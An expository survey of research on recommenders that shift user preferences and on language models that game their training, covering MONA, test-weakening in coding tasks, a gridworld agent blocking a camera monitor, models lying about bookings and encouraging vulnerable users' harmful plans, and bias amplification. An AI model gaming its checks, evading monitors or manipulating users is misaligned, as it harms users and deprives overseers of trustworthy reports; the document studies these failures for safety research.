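The method starts from a platform's logs, which record the slate sₜ (the list of items the recommender showed) and the item xₜ that the user chose at each step t. The user's preferences uₜ are hidden. Carroll and colleagues represent items and preferences as vectors and measure engagement by the product xₜᵀuₜ, which is high when the item suits the user.

Inferring preferences from choices requires a choice model, a rule for how preferences produce choices. They assume the conditional logit model, which is standard in economics:

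P(x | s, u) ∝ P(s = x) · exp(β xᵀu).

P(s = x) is the item's share of the slate, and β is how consistently the user picks what suits her. If half of a slate suits her perfectly (xᵀu = 1) and the other half leaves her indifferent (xᵀu = 0), she picks from the first half 73% of the time when β is 1 and 98% when β is 4.

A neural network then takes a user's past slates and choices and outputs a probability distribution over her next preferences. The choice model converts this distribution into a prediction of her next choice. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the logged choices, so it doesn't require data on users' actual preferences.

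To predict the effect of a new recommender on a user, the designer runs a loop:

1. The network estimates the user's preferences from her history.
2. The new recommender picks a slate.
3. The program draws a choice from the probabilities that the choice model gives.
4. The program adds the slate and the choice to her history and returns to step 1.

Averaging over many runs gives the preferences she would probably have after any number of steps.

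This assumes much less than Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulation did, because only the choice model is given and the network has to learn how preferences change. But the method still relies heavily on the choice model. Different preferences can produce exactly the same choices, so a network that predicts behaviour perfectly might still be wrong about what people want. Carroll and colleagues note this problem and report that it did no harm in their experiment.

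### Measuring distance from a safe shift

They don't try to define a bad shift. The designer instead lists some "safe shifts", courses of preferences that seem unlikely to be very harmful, and treats large departures from them as suspect. The distance between what a recommender π does to a user and a safe shift is

D = Σₜ E[xₜᵀuₜ − xₜᵀuₜˢᵃᶠᵉ].

Here xₜ is what the user chose under π, uₜ represents her preferences at that point, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ represents the preferences she would have had under the safe shift. If she chooses an item worth 1 under her current preferences but 0.2 under her safe preferences, that choice adds 0.8 to the distance.

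They use two safe shifts. The first is no change, so uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is always the user's initial preferences, u₀. The second is what they call natural preference shifts, which would ideally be how her preferences would develop if she could see and take in all the available content herself. Nobody can observe that, so they substitute the preferences she would have after random recommendations, uₜʳⁿᵈ. To estimate these for a user whose history comes from a different recommender, one network infers her initial preferences from her later choices, and another simulates forward from there. These estimates were somewhat less accurate than ordinary forward predictions.

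The penalised objective is engagement minus ν₁ times the first distance and ν₂ times the second. Each distance contains engagement itself, so the terms can be regrouped. After rescaling, the objective becomes

E[Σₜ xₜᵀuₜ + ν₁′ xₜᵀu₀ + ν₂′ xₜᵀuₜʳⁿᵈ].

The recommender therefore maximises a weighted sum of three scores, which measure how well the same choices suit the user's current preferences, her initial ones, and the ones she would have had under random recommendations. The experiments weighted all three equally, with ν₁ and ν₂ both set to one third.

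### A world where manipulation pays

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. Each preference and each item is a point on a circle, given by an angle. Engagement is the cosine of the angle between the two points, which ranges from 1 when they match perfectly to −1 when they are opposite each other.

The users' preferences start around 130°. The consistency of their choices, β, depends on where their preferences lie on the circle, with a peak of 1 at 80° and a higher peak of 4 at 270°. Under the choice model, a user who sees an even mix of all content averages an engagement of about 0.45 at 80° and 0.86 at 270°. A recommender can therefore nearly double a user's engagement by moving her preferences from 80° to 270°, because her choices become more predictable. The researchers acknowledge that they designed the environment so that a long-horizon learner would act on its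 incentive to manipulate.

The rule for preference change comes from a 2021 economic theory by Bernheim and colleagues, in which people partly choose their preferences. Simulated users tend to adopt preferences that would make them enjoy the feed they expect in future, and they expect it to resemble what is most common in their current feed. If a feed fills with football, a user expects more football and gradually comes to like it.

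The logs contained 10,000 ten-step trajectories, including 7,500 for training. The network predicted preferences in the remaining trajectories almost as well as exact inference with the true rule. It also did fairly well with a somewhat incorrect choice model, though larger errors in that model made its predictions worse. Incorrect choice models also predicted choices less well, which a designer could detect in real data.

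These logs were unusually helpful. In half of the trajectories, the recommender picked at random from a set of slates that each concentrated on one kind of content. In the other half, it showed an even mix 80% of the time and otherwise picked from the same set. About 40% of all logged slates therefore matched what the random recommender would show, and no slate depended on what the user liked. A real platform's logs come mostly from recommenders that choose items predicted to appeal to the user.

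### What the penalty changed

Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders with PPO, either myopically or with a discount factor of 0.99, and let each choose among six slates. In the first experiment the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, and the evaluation used the users' true preferences:

| Recommender | Engagement | Fit to initial preferences | Fit to preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
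|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by shifting users' preferences far from where they started and into one small region. Users' eventual choices had zero value on average when judged by their initial preferences. The myopic recommender shifted preferences in the same direction but less far, even though it gained nothing from later clicks. The penalty depends on users' actual preferences, so it covers this kind of side effect, which a path-specific objective does not.

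The penalty reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by about 30%, but that figure overstates the loss for many platforms. The unpenalised long-horizon recommender had gained part of that engagement by making users easier to please. Recommenders have also traditionally been myopic, and the penalised long-horizon recommender had only about 8% less engagement than the unpenalised myopic one. For myopic recommenders, the penalty raised both engagement and the sum. It's not clear why, and Carroll and colleagues describe the behaviour of penalised myopic recommenders as somewhat arbitrary.

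The rise in the sum from 6.33 to 16.05 mainly shows that the training worked, because the penalised recommender was trained on that sum. Comparing the two unpenalised recommenders is a fairer test of the sum as a metric, since neither was trained on it. The long-horizon recommender scored lower, 6.33 against 9.69, and also shifted users' preferences further. The metric therefore gave the lower score to the recommender that its designers judged more manipulative.

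The published standard errors are all below 0.1, but they describe averages over 1,000 simulated trajectories and don't show how much the results would vary between training runs of the recommenders.

### How far can the learned model be trusted?

A designer who uses the method before deployment has no access to true preferences, and may have to train the recommender inside the learned model as well. The second experiment tested both steps:

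| Recommender (all long-horizon) | True engagement | Predicted engagement | True sum | Predicted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised, trained on simulated users | 7.49 | 5.58 | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Penalised, trained on simulated users | 5.28 | 5.42 | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Unpenalised, trained in the learned model | 6.40 | 6.49 | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalised, trained in the learned model | 5.48 | 5.78 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

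Training inside the learned model worked almost as well as training on the users. The penalised recommender's true sum was 15.52, compared with 16.05 when it was trained on the users, and engagement was slightly higher. This is encouraging given that in REALab, an agent trained against a learned tampering detector found a form of tampering that the detector often missed. The recommender could have learned to cause shifts that the learned preference model fails to predict, but it may have had little chance to, since it could choose among only six slates.

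The model's predictions were close to correct for penalised recommenders but much too favourable for unpenalised ones, with predicted sums of 8.91 and 7.17 when the actual sums were 6.33 and 3.36. It predicted that users would stay closer to their original preferences than they did. This is probably because a recommender that pushes toward one region at every step produces histories unlike any in the randomised logs, in which case the model is least reliable for the recommenders that most need checking.

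Carroll and colleagues emphasise that the estimates rank the recommenders correctly. This holds for the most important comparison, since both penalised recommenders score well above both unpenalised ones. The estimates reverse the order of the two penalised recommenders, but those two have similar scores. A correct ranking is enough to choose between candidates, but not to decide whether any of them is safe to deploy. A designer who accepted any predicted sum above 7 would approve a recommender whose true sum was 3.36.

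### How a penalty can reward holding users still

Like other penalties on influence, this one can reward a recommender for preventing changes in users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues say that they don't want a system that tries to keep preferences static, and that optimising the first distance blindly would produce one. They added the random-recommendation baseline partly because people's preferences also change for ordinary reasons.

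That baseline changes the target but doesn't remove the incentive. As an illustration, suppose that random recommendations would move a user from 130° to 80°, and that she always chooses something that matches her current preferences exactly. Each choice then scores as follows, depending on where the recommender keeps her:

| Her preferences | Current | Initial (130°) | Random (80°) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
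| Stay at 130° | 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 2.64 |
| Stop at 105° | 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 2.81 |
| Move to 80° | 1 | 0.64 | 1 | 2.64 |
| Move to 270° | 1 | −0.77 | −0.98 | −0.75 |

The penalty correctly makes the manipulative move to 270° a bad choice. But with only the first two scores, the recommender does best by keeping her at 130°, where she started. With all three, it does best by holding her at 105°, halfway between 130° and the 80° she would have reached. The recommender would gain by slowing her down even if she had good reasons of her own for moving to 80°.

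The path test gives the same result, since her real preferences still determine what she chooses. A path-specific objective removes that path by using the baseline preferences to predict her clicks as well.

The results contain a hint of this problem. With the penalised long-horizon recommender, users' choices suited their initial preferences (6.21) better than the preferences they actually held (5.28). The first "distance" was therefore negative, which the objective counts as a bonus. The objective can thus reward a recommender for giving people what they used to want at the expense of what they want now.

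Detecting this on a real platform would take a separate measure. One candidate is Barrier-to-Exit, which is meant to capture how hard a recommender makes it for users to change their preferences. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) adapts it to a large dataset of Amazon book recommendations. However, the barrier is calculated only for users who did change their preferences, so the measure would miss anyone whom a recommender had prevented from changing theirs.

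### Which preferences should count?

Which preference shifts count as safe depends on which of a person's changing preferences a system should serve. Carroll, Dragan, Russell and two new co-authors address this question in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They use a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, which adds a set Θ of cognitive states to the usual states and actions. A cognitive state θ includes whatever affects a person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

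They call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every θ the person could reach. In that case, the designer has to say which evaluations count. The paper compares eight ways of doing so:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts at each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at that step | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Rewards any influence she approves of afterwards |
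| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Can lock her preferences in |
| Natural shifts | The person as she would have been without the system | Can't help her improve beyond that |
| Constrained real-time | As in real-time reward, but the system may not alter the course of her preferences | Usually leaves only doing nothing |
| Myopic | The person as she is now, ignoring the future | Allows tricks that pay at once |
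| Privileged | A version of her that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to pick the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version of her | Often leaves only doing nothing |

Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks are closest to optimising real-time reward, since each click reflects the user's state at that moment. In one example, Bob hates conspiracy theories until he believes in them. Showing him the first one gives a reward of -100 and each later one gives +100, so influencing him increases total reward in any run of three or more steps. The paper proves a more general result for simple cases with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change between them. If the average reward after the change can be higher than the best average without it, a real-time objective will favour causing the change once the horizon is long enough.

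Other kinds of influence increase engagement only over a short horizon. In another of the paper's examples, clickbait gets more clicks at first but later makes users lose trust in the recommendations, so a myopic recommender shows it while one that plans further ahead doesn't. According to the paper, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

The paper proposes ParetoUD, which first rules out any policy that some reachable version of the person would rate below having no system. Among the remaining policies, it picks one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. It allows influence that every version welcomes, but one version's objection is enough to block a policy, which leaves only inaction in Bob's case.

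The most serious difficulty is finding a general rule. In one of the paper's examples, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise while she is tired and scrolling on her couch. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once energised she wants them, even for times when she is tired. This example has the same rewards and transitions as Bob's. Many people would approve of the nudge and object to the conspiracy theories, but a rule based only on the mathematical structure has to treat the two cases alike. A designer therefore needs some outside reason to trust Diana's preferences once she is energised more than Bob's after his conversion.

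One possible defence of real-time reward is that if Bob really gets 100 from each conspiracy theory, converting him is good for him. The paper answers that this assumes his enjoyment as a believer and his earlier aversion are on the same scale. It also considers letting the earlier Bob state an objection large enough to outweigh all the later rewards. But the later Bob could then raise his own figures, and neither would have a reason to stop.

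The 2022 penalised objective is roughly the sum of three rows of the table: real-time reward, initial reward and natural shifts. Carroll and colleagues described it as hedging their bets about which preferences matter. In Bob's case, it works if the designer records his preferences before he becomes a believer. Once he is converted, a further conspiracy theory scores +100 by his current preferences, but −100 by his initial preferences and −100 by those he would have had without the system, so the system does not convert him. If he is already a believer at the start, only the natural-shift term is negative, because he would lose interest without the system, and the other two terms outweigh it.

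The same arithmetic also stops the trainer from nudging Diana if she starts out tired. Combining baselines therefore makes a recommender less likely to move users from their starting point, whether the change would be good or bad. That seems a reasonable default for political opinions on a news feed, but not for a tutor, or for users whose tastes an earlier recommender has distorted. In those cases the designer has to argue for particular preferences, and more accurate prediction won't help with that.

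### Attempts on real logs

Researchers have since tried parts of the method on real data. Cai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal View for Item-level Effect of Recommendation on User Preference*, estimated how recommending one item changes the chance that a user likes another. They grouped records from two public datasets by time, to avoid confusing an item's effect with changing trends. Within each group, they matched users who had received the recommendation with similar users who hadn't. This gave an average effect for each pair of items, which a platform could use to identify items that tend to worsen echo chambers. These estimates don't predict how a new recommender would change a user's preferences over many steps, and they assume that only time and the measured user features need correcting for.

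*Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) trains a model that follows changes in taste in real datasets, such as a reader suddenly losing interest in children's books. A penalty would need to predict the changes that recommendations cause, but this model mainly deals with changes that have external causes, as *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) points out.

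Other work combines real and simulated data. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) takes starting profiles for 100 users and 100 films from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, and then changes the users' profiles by an assumed rule. The paper's reason for simulating the changes is that comparing recommenders requires knowing how users would react to alternatives they never saw, and existing datasets don't contain this information.

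Some platforms publish partly randomised logs. The short-video dataset KuaiRand, for example, comes from a service that occasionally replaced one video in a user's list with a random one. *When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the random videos with the ordinary recommendations for the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos. The average watch ratio, roughly the share of a video that people watched, was 0.336 for ordinary recommendations and 0.133 for random ones. The comparison shows how different people's behaviour looks when a recommender picks what to show to whom, though it doesn't measure any change in preferences. To estimate the random baseline, a model trained only on ordinary logs would have to predict reactions to much less suitable content.

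The assumed choice model is another weak point. Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025), in *From Monolith to Mosaic*, simulated 2,461 MovieLens users over two years with 14 simple choice models and compared the results with what those people watched. With one common recommender, the model that fit best overall was the best fit for only 25.8% of users. The differences in average fit were small, and none of the 14 was the logit model that Carroll and colleagues assumed. Still, a method that infers preferences from choices could treat a difference in how people choose as a difference in what they want, and assuming a single choice model for everyone makes that more likely.

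KuaiRand's random videos can't directly provide the random baseline either, because the rest of each list was still personalised. To observe that baseline, a platform would have to show some users only random recommendations for the whole period. Cai and colleagues used historical records partly because even trials that force a single item on users can harm their experience.

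## What happens when the learner is a language model?

Language models have learned to weaken the tests that score them and to manipulate the simulated users who rate them. In small experiments, an objective that removes the incentive to plan ahead prevented models from weakening the tests. Nobody seems to have tried such an objective against the manipulation of simulated users.

### Foresight from an overseer

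The objective is called MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed training a model one step at a time and letting an overseer's forecasts supply the foresight that this removes. (Sebastian Farquhar also led the work on path-specific objectives.)

MONA addresses multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means scoring well in a way the designer wouldn't want, and a multi-step hack takes at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. For example, an assistant might get its user hooked on a game and then collect her high ratings. MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as flattering the user just before she gives a rating.

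Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its immediate reward and the discounted rewards that follow. MONA replaces those later rewards with a forecast, and chooses the action aᵢ in state sᵢ to maximise

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects.

In the earlier example of the assistant and the game, ordinary training credits the hook with all 47 points. MONA credits it with the first session's 2 points plus the overseer's forecast of its future good. Honest help earns 3 points in that session, so the hook scores higher only if the overseer expects it to do over 1 point more future good than honest help. Honest help therefore scores higher even if she doesn't notice that the game is addictive, as long as she sees no particular benefit in it.

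Farquhar and colleagues used the path test to prove the corresponding result about incentives. At step i, a MONA agent has an instrumental control incentive over the current state, the immediate reward and the approval, but not over any later state or reward. An ordinary agent has one over all of them. The MONA agent lacks the later incentives because later rewards don't count toward the score that trains its current action, and no path leads from them to that score. The MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by misleading the overseer about where an action will lead.

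Removing the incentive doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because an agent could still set up a hack by accident if the first step happens to look good for other reasons. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than an agent searching for hacks.

The MONA paper also proves that the approach needn't limit an agent to its overseer's ability. If the approval equals the reward an expert would collect after the action, MONA does at least as well as the expert. If it equals the reward the best possible policy would collect, MONA finds the best policy. But in both results, success means collecting the reward as written. When that reward is flawed, the best policy may be the hack, and a perfect forecast of reward would then teach it, so the forecast has to reflect what the overseer wants.

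### Writing tests that are easy to pass

The main experiment gave a language model some control over its own evaluation. The model read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a program to pass them. Another language model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but its instructions didn't mention whether the tests covered the problem. The program's score was the share of the tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. A perfect score for the tests was worth a tenth of a perfect score for the program. Separately, a hidden set of ten to twenty good tests per problem measured whether the program really worked.

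The learner was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024. It could already solve such problems, so to leave room for improvement, the prompt told it that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. The dataset had 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds. The two methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the program's score also counted toward the earlier step of writing the tests.

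The ordinary learner ended with the higher observed reward but did badly on the hidden tests. The MONA learner had a lower observed reward but wrote working programs much more often. The results appear as training curves, without a table of final scores, but sample answers illustrate the difference. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary learner was given a problem about sorting a list. It wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA learner called Python's sorting function. Later in training, the ordinary learner settled on repeating one test and writing a program that returned a constant.

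The change began before it was clear in the curves. In another problem, the task was to write a program that capitalises the first and last letter of every word in a string. After 300 to 400 steps, the ordinary learner's test inputs were all single words or empty, while the MONA learner's also included whole sentences, single letters and a string of spaces. Both sets of tests contained mistakes.

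If the first step rewarded only correctness, ten copies of a trivial test would score as well as ten thorough ones, so it isn't obvious why MONA avoided easy tests. Filan (2025) raised this objection in a podcast interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers. Lindner replied that the rater probably favoured thoroughness as well as correctness, despite its instructions, and that this was probably the main reason for the result. The team never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone. Lindner argued that the imperfect rater was a reasonable model of a person, who would also find ten identical tests strange.

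So the experiment shows that MONA works when the overseer at least slightly prefers the better action. That is still useful, because the same slight preference didn't protect the ordinary learner, which could give up a little of the test score, weighted at only 0.1, and gain more from the program.

### Blocking the camera

A toy gridworld allowed longer plans and exact measurements. The agent moves around a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. It earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The designer wants only one box in the hole, but the agent can block the camera's view with a box and then push both into the hole.

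The second box is worth another point and would stop being worthwhile only if it took 100 extra steps, which is more than an episode allows. The hidden score instead gives 1 point for the first box and subtracts 1 for the second. The approval came from the value function of a policy that maximizes this hidden score, so the overseer, like REALab's evaluator, in effect already knew how to do the task properly.

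Farquhar and colleagues trained small neural networks with PPO, averaging over ten runs for each method. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from their released data and adds a version in which the approval is itself learned:

| Learner | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the intended task | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
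| MONA, ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| MONA, best run with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% | Not given |

The researchers started a MONA learner from a policy that always blocked the camera, to rule out that MONA learners avoided the hack only because they never found it. It unlearned the hack and learned the intended task in about as many steps as a learner starting from scratch. This is the paper's best evidence that the objective changes what training reinforces, not just what the agent happens to try. The evidence comes from three runs with similar results.

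They also used value iteration, which computes the best policy directly, to vary how far ahead the agent optimised, from 1 step (MONA) to all 50 (ordinary reinforcement learning). With accurate approval, the one-step agent did the intended task, and blocking the camera became more common as the horizon grew. Random noise in the approval made the one-step agent less reliable, so agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with heavy noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking. With no approval, short-horizon agents couldn't do the task, though they hacked less than agents with very noisy approval.

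A designer would have to choose that horizon conservatively, because on a real task they can't count the steps of a hack they haven't thought of. The number of steps matters because a longer hack allows a longer safe horizon. In a variant where the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, longer horizons stayed safe because the hack took longer.

Heath's extension appears to be the only one published so far. It confirmed the contrast between MONA and ordinary PPO from the released data, without a full rerun. Its new contribution is to replace the ideal approval with two simple classifiers trained on example behaviour. One predicts whether an action belongs to the intended behaviour, and the other predicts whether it belongs to the hack. The approval is the difference between the two predictions.

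The learned approval produced no hacking, but this is weak evidence of safety because the agent was too weak to carry out the hack. Its best run did the intended task, pushing a box into a hole, only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most of the results come from single runs. The classifiers also learned from examples of the hack, whereas MONA's main advantage is that the overseer doesn't need to recognise a hack.

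No one seems to have repeated the language-model experiments. An exact repeat would be difficult outside Google, because the training procedure includes proprietary details.

### Forecasts that depend on outcomes

An overseer could forecast better by finding out what happens next, but this can bring the incentive back. In a task about loan applications, ordinary training taught the model to pass on forbidden information in disguise, while MONA didn't. The behaviour returned under MONA when the approval came from letting a frozen model finish the task, because the learner could gain by steering the frozen model even though it no longer gained by coordinating with its own later steps.

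The same would presumably happen in the programming task if the rater scored each set of tests by how well some later program did on them. Easy tests would then earn more approval, and the learner would again have an incentive to write them.

Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of producing the approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer judges an action | Main weakness |
|---|---|
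| Predicts how well she could finish the task from there | No credit for plans she couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the agent carries on | No credit for good plans she doesn't understand |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high score that comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task herself and scores the result | The agent may nudge her into completing a hack |
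| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Excludes only hacks that the simulator doesn't reproduce |
| Lets the agent finish for real | Same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second option to be right in many cases, and their main experiments used it. Nobody has yet measured how safety and performance change from one row to the next in a realistic task. Heath built software for such comparisons, but the short training runs can't answer the question.

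Developers can score intermediate steps with little effort by running the task to the end many times and seeing which steps tend to lead to success. MONA's restriction rules out such methods, so someone has to judge the steps without seeing the result.

### What one-step training leaves in place

In the programming task, the model could also cheat in a single step by writing a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. Lindner told Filan that this sometimes happened, and the penalty on long programs was there to prevent it. MONA does not help prevent this kind of cheating. Farquhar and colleagues say it does not help with flattery either, which they expect other methods to deal with.

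Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are easier to detect and fix because a single step offers fewer ways to mislead an overseer. How much this helps depends on the size of the step, which for a language model can be a whole program or a long reply. They advise making steps no larger than the overseer can judge accurately, but they don't know how small that would be for a very capable system, and it might be quite small.

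Filan also raised an objection from the researcher Richard Ngo. An overseer decides whether to approve an action by imagining where it leads, and she can be wrong. Suppose an AI is writing a book one paragraph at a time, and its opening would lead to propaganda for AI. If the overseer imagines the finished book and likes it, perhaps because she expects it to sell, she approves the opening. Training on her approval then rewards the first step of a long plan, even though the training optimizes only one step at a time.

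The incentive theorem allows for this because the agent still has an incentive to control the approval. Lindner answered a related point by arguing that a misleading plan would have to look at least as good to the overseer as a straightforward one, and that the odd plans a system is likely to stumble on will usually look worse. That seems plausible for current models, but it is less reassuring for a system that can predict well what its overseer will like.

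The other drawback is lost performance. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol, move 37, that top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer couldn't have forecast its value, so an agent trained with MONA would have had trouble learning it. In Go this would be purely a loss, because winning is exactly what the designer wants. When the reward may have flaws, a strategy that no one understands could be either brilliant or a hack, and an agent trained with MONA misses both. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, since they consider the harm from current hacks limited and think developers can still monitor and patch them.

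### Manipulating 2% of users

Williams and Carroll studied models that influence the people who rate them, whereas the model in the programming task influenced the tests that scored it. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model from 2024, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A second language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10 from their point of view. They used the top sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones.

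In the conversations, users asked for support with a personal problem, help with a booking, advice on trying something risky, or an opinion on politics. Harmful behaviour emerged in all four situations within a few rounds of training, although the model had been through safety training and started out mostly harmless. When the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see, the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. When a simulated pharmacist with a gambling habit asked whether she could sell medicine from her workplace and replace it after a win, the trained model called the plan clever and told her to watch the inventory.

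Most people wouldn't reward such advice, so Williams and Carroll varied the share of users who would. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving the others appropriate advice. The background notes described vulnerable users as gullible, but the model didn't need this cue. In a version with equal numbers of both groups, it learned to use an arbitrary one, a liking for red or blue, and learned it faster. When the opening messages were identical and the model had to tell users apart during the conversation, it behaved harmfully with 75% of vulnerable users and 20% of the others.

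Targeting vulnerable users makes the problem hard to notice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity barely detected the change, and they detected none when only 2% of users were vulnerable. When the model could write out its reasoning, it usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

They tried two remedies, neither of which was an objective that removes the incentive to influence evaluators or users. One was to mix in examples from safety training, which made up as much as 75% of the data. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so it could make a harmful model look safer.

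The other was a filter, in which a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations before training and removed those it judged harmful. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination, which the filter often missed. REALab's tampering detector failed in much the same way, because in both cases the learner still gained from anything the check missed.

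Path-specific objectives and penalties on preference shifts appear in the discussion of earlier work but not in the experiments. We can still work out roughly where such objectives would help. In the risky-advice conversations, the model's first reply affects whether the user goes ahead, and users who do so have a good experience and rate the later reply more highly. Myopic training, which trains each reply only on its own score, would remove the incentive to use the first reply to raise the later rating. The support conversations have only one reply each, so myopic training would change nothing there.

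Freezing the user's preferences wouldn't help there either, because the vulnerable users already want encouragement before the model replies. Williams and Carroll call the behaviour "feedback gaming" rather than tampering because the model exploits weaknesses that users already have and needn't change them. The most promising change would be to train on an overseer's approval instead of the user's rating. The filter results suggest that the overseer would have to recognise subtle steering, which GPT-4o-mini often failed to do.

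The experiments had no real users, and Williams and Carroll acknowledge that parts of the set-up were unrealistic, such as a booking system that always fails. They found similar effects in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and produced no more harm than training on one or two turns, so these results don't show what a good long-term optimiser would do with a user.

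### The gridworlds again, in text

These experiments all involve training, but a model can earn high reward and miss the goal without any training on the task. In Çağatan and Zhao's tomato world, for example, GPT-5-mini scored 13.26 on the observed reward and 3.41 on the hidden one. In another of their text gridworlds, where a supervisor is sometimes present and the agent can take a forbidden shortcut, it scored 28.09 observed and 13.39 hidden.

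Some of these gaps are not exploits. The models took the short cut whether or not the supervisor was there, so they weren't exploiting her absence. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini got stuck moving back and forth between two cells to collect a small reward, and continued even after noting in its reasoning that it was oscillating. Çağatan and Zhao call this reward hacking, but completing the laps would have earned more observed reward. GPT-5-mini earned only 9.43 of a possible 50 or so, while a larger model that completed the laps earned 24.07.

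The researchers trained four Qwen2.5 models, released in 2024, with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. Training on the observed reward raised that reward, but the hidden reward stayed flat or fell. According to the researchers, a language model starts out fairly competent, so it quickly finds a behavior that gets reward and stops exploring before it finds the safer policy. The problem persisted with larger models, more precise credit for individual actions, prompts that encouraged exploration, and training that kept the model's choices more varied.

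If that explanation is right, removing an incentive may not be enough. A MONA learner in the tomato world would still have to try watering the tomatoes before an overseer could approve of it. Çağatan and Zhao didn't test any incentive-removing objective, and their models are all well behind current ones. More capable models might be better at both understanding the intended task and finding exploits, so it's hard to guess how the gap would change.

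### Accurate ratings that amplify a bias

A model can also skew its own training even when every rating is accurate. In the standard method of learning from human preferences, a model produces several answers to each prompt, people pick the better ones, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Training then raises the predicted reward of the model's answers. People can choose only among the answers the model produced, and their choices don't record their reasons.

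Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built a model to exploit this. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", it gave either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a worse answer that didn't, about equally often. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41.21% of the pairs, the preferred answer mentioned AI and the rejected one didn't. The reverse occurred in 0.12%. When people ranked the answers, the figures were 36.05% and 1.31%.

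When the judge, GPT-4.1, compared two answers with similar content, it preferred the one without the keyword "AI" 79.4% of the time. But the reward model trained on its rankings gave the higher score to the one with "AI" 76.9% of the time. Training the language model further with either of two standard methods, PPO or DPO, raised the share of answers that mentioned AI from 19.4% to 100%. Without further training, selecting the answer with the highest predicted reward out of 16 raised the share from 20% to 60%.

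Hahm and colleagues got similar increases, by selection, with nine other biases, including promotion of Coca-Cola, sexist claims and statements in favour of the model's own survival. The share also rose when they used outside reward models that penalised the keyword, because the better answers still contained it. It didn't rise when biased and unbiased answers were equally good. Pairs in which the biased answer was better had an effect even when they made up only 5% of an otherwise normal dataset. The skewed data could also pass the bias on to other models, though less strongly. In one model that had no link between the keyword and quality, the share rose from 10.0% to 21.4%.

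"Tampering" is a slightly misleading name for this. The feedback is accurate, because the preferred answers really are better, and the model gains nothing when its bias spreads. The closest parallel is the Q-learner that decoupled approval failed to protect. A correlation in the data misled that learner even though it had no incentive to tamper. MONA wouldn't help, since this training already scores each answer on its own. Decoupled approval wouldn't help either, because it corrects for false scores, and here the scores are accurate but the better answers also carry some other trait.

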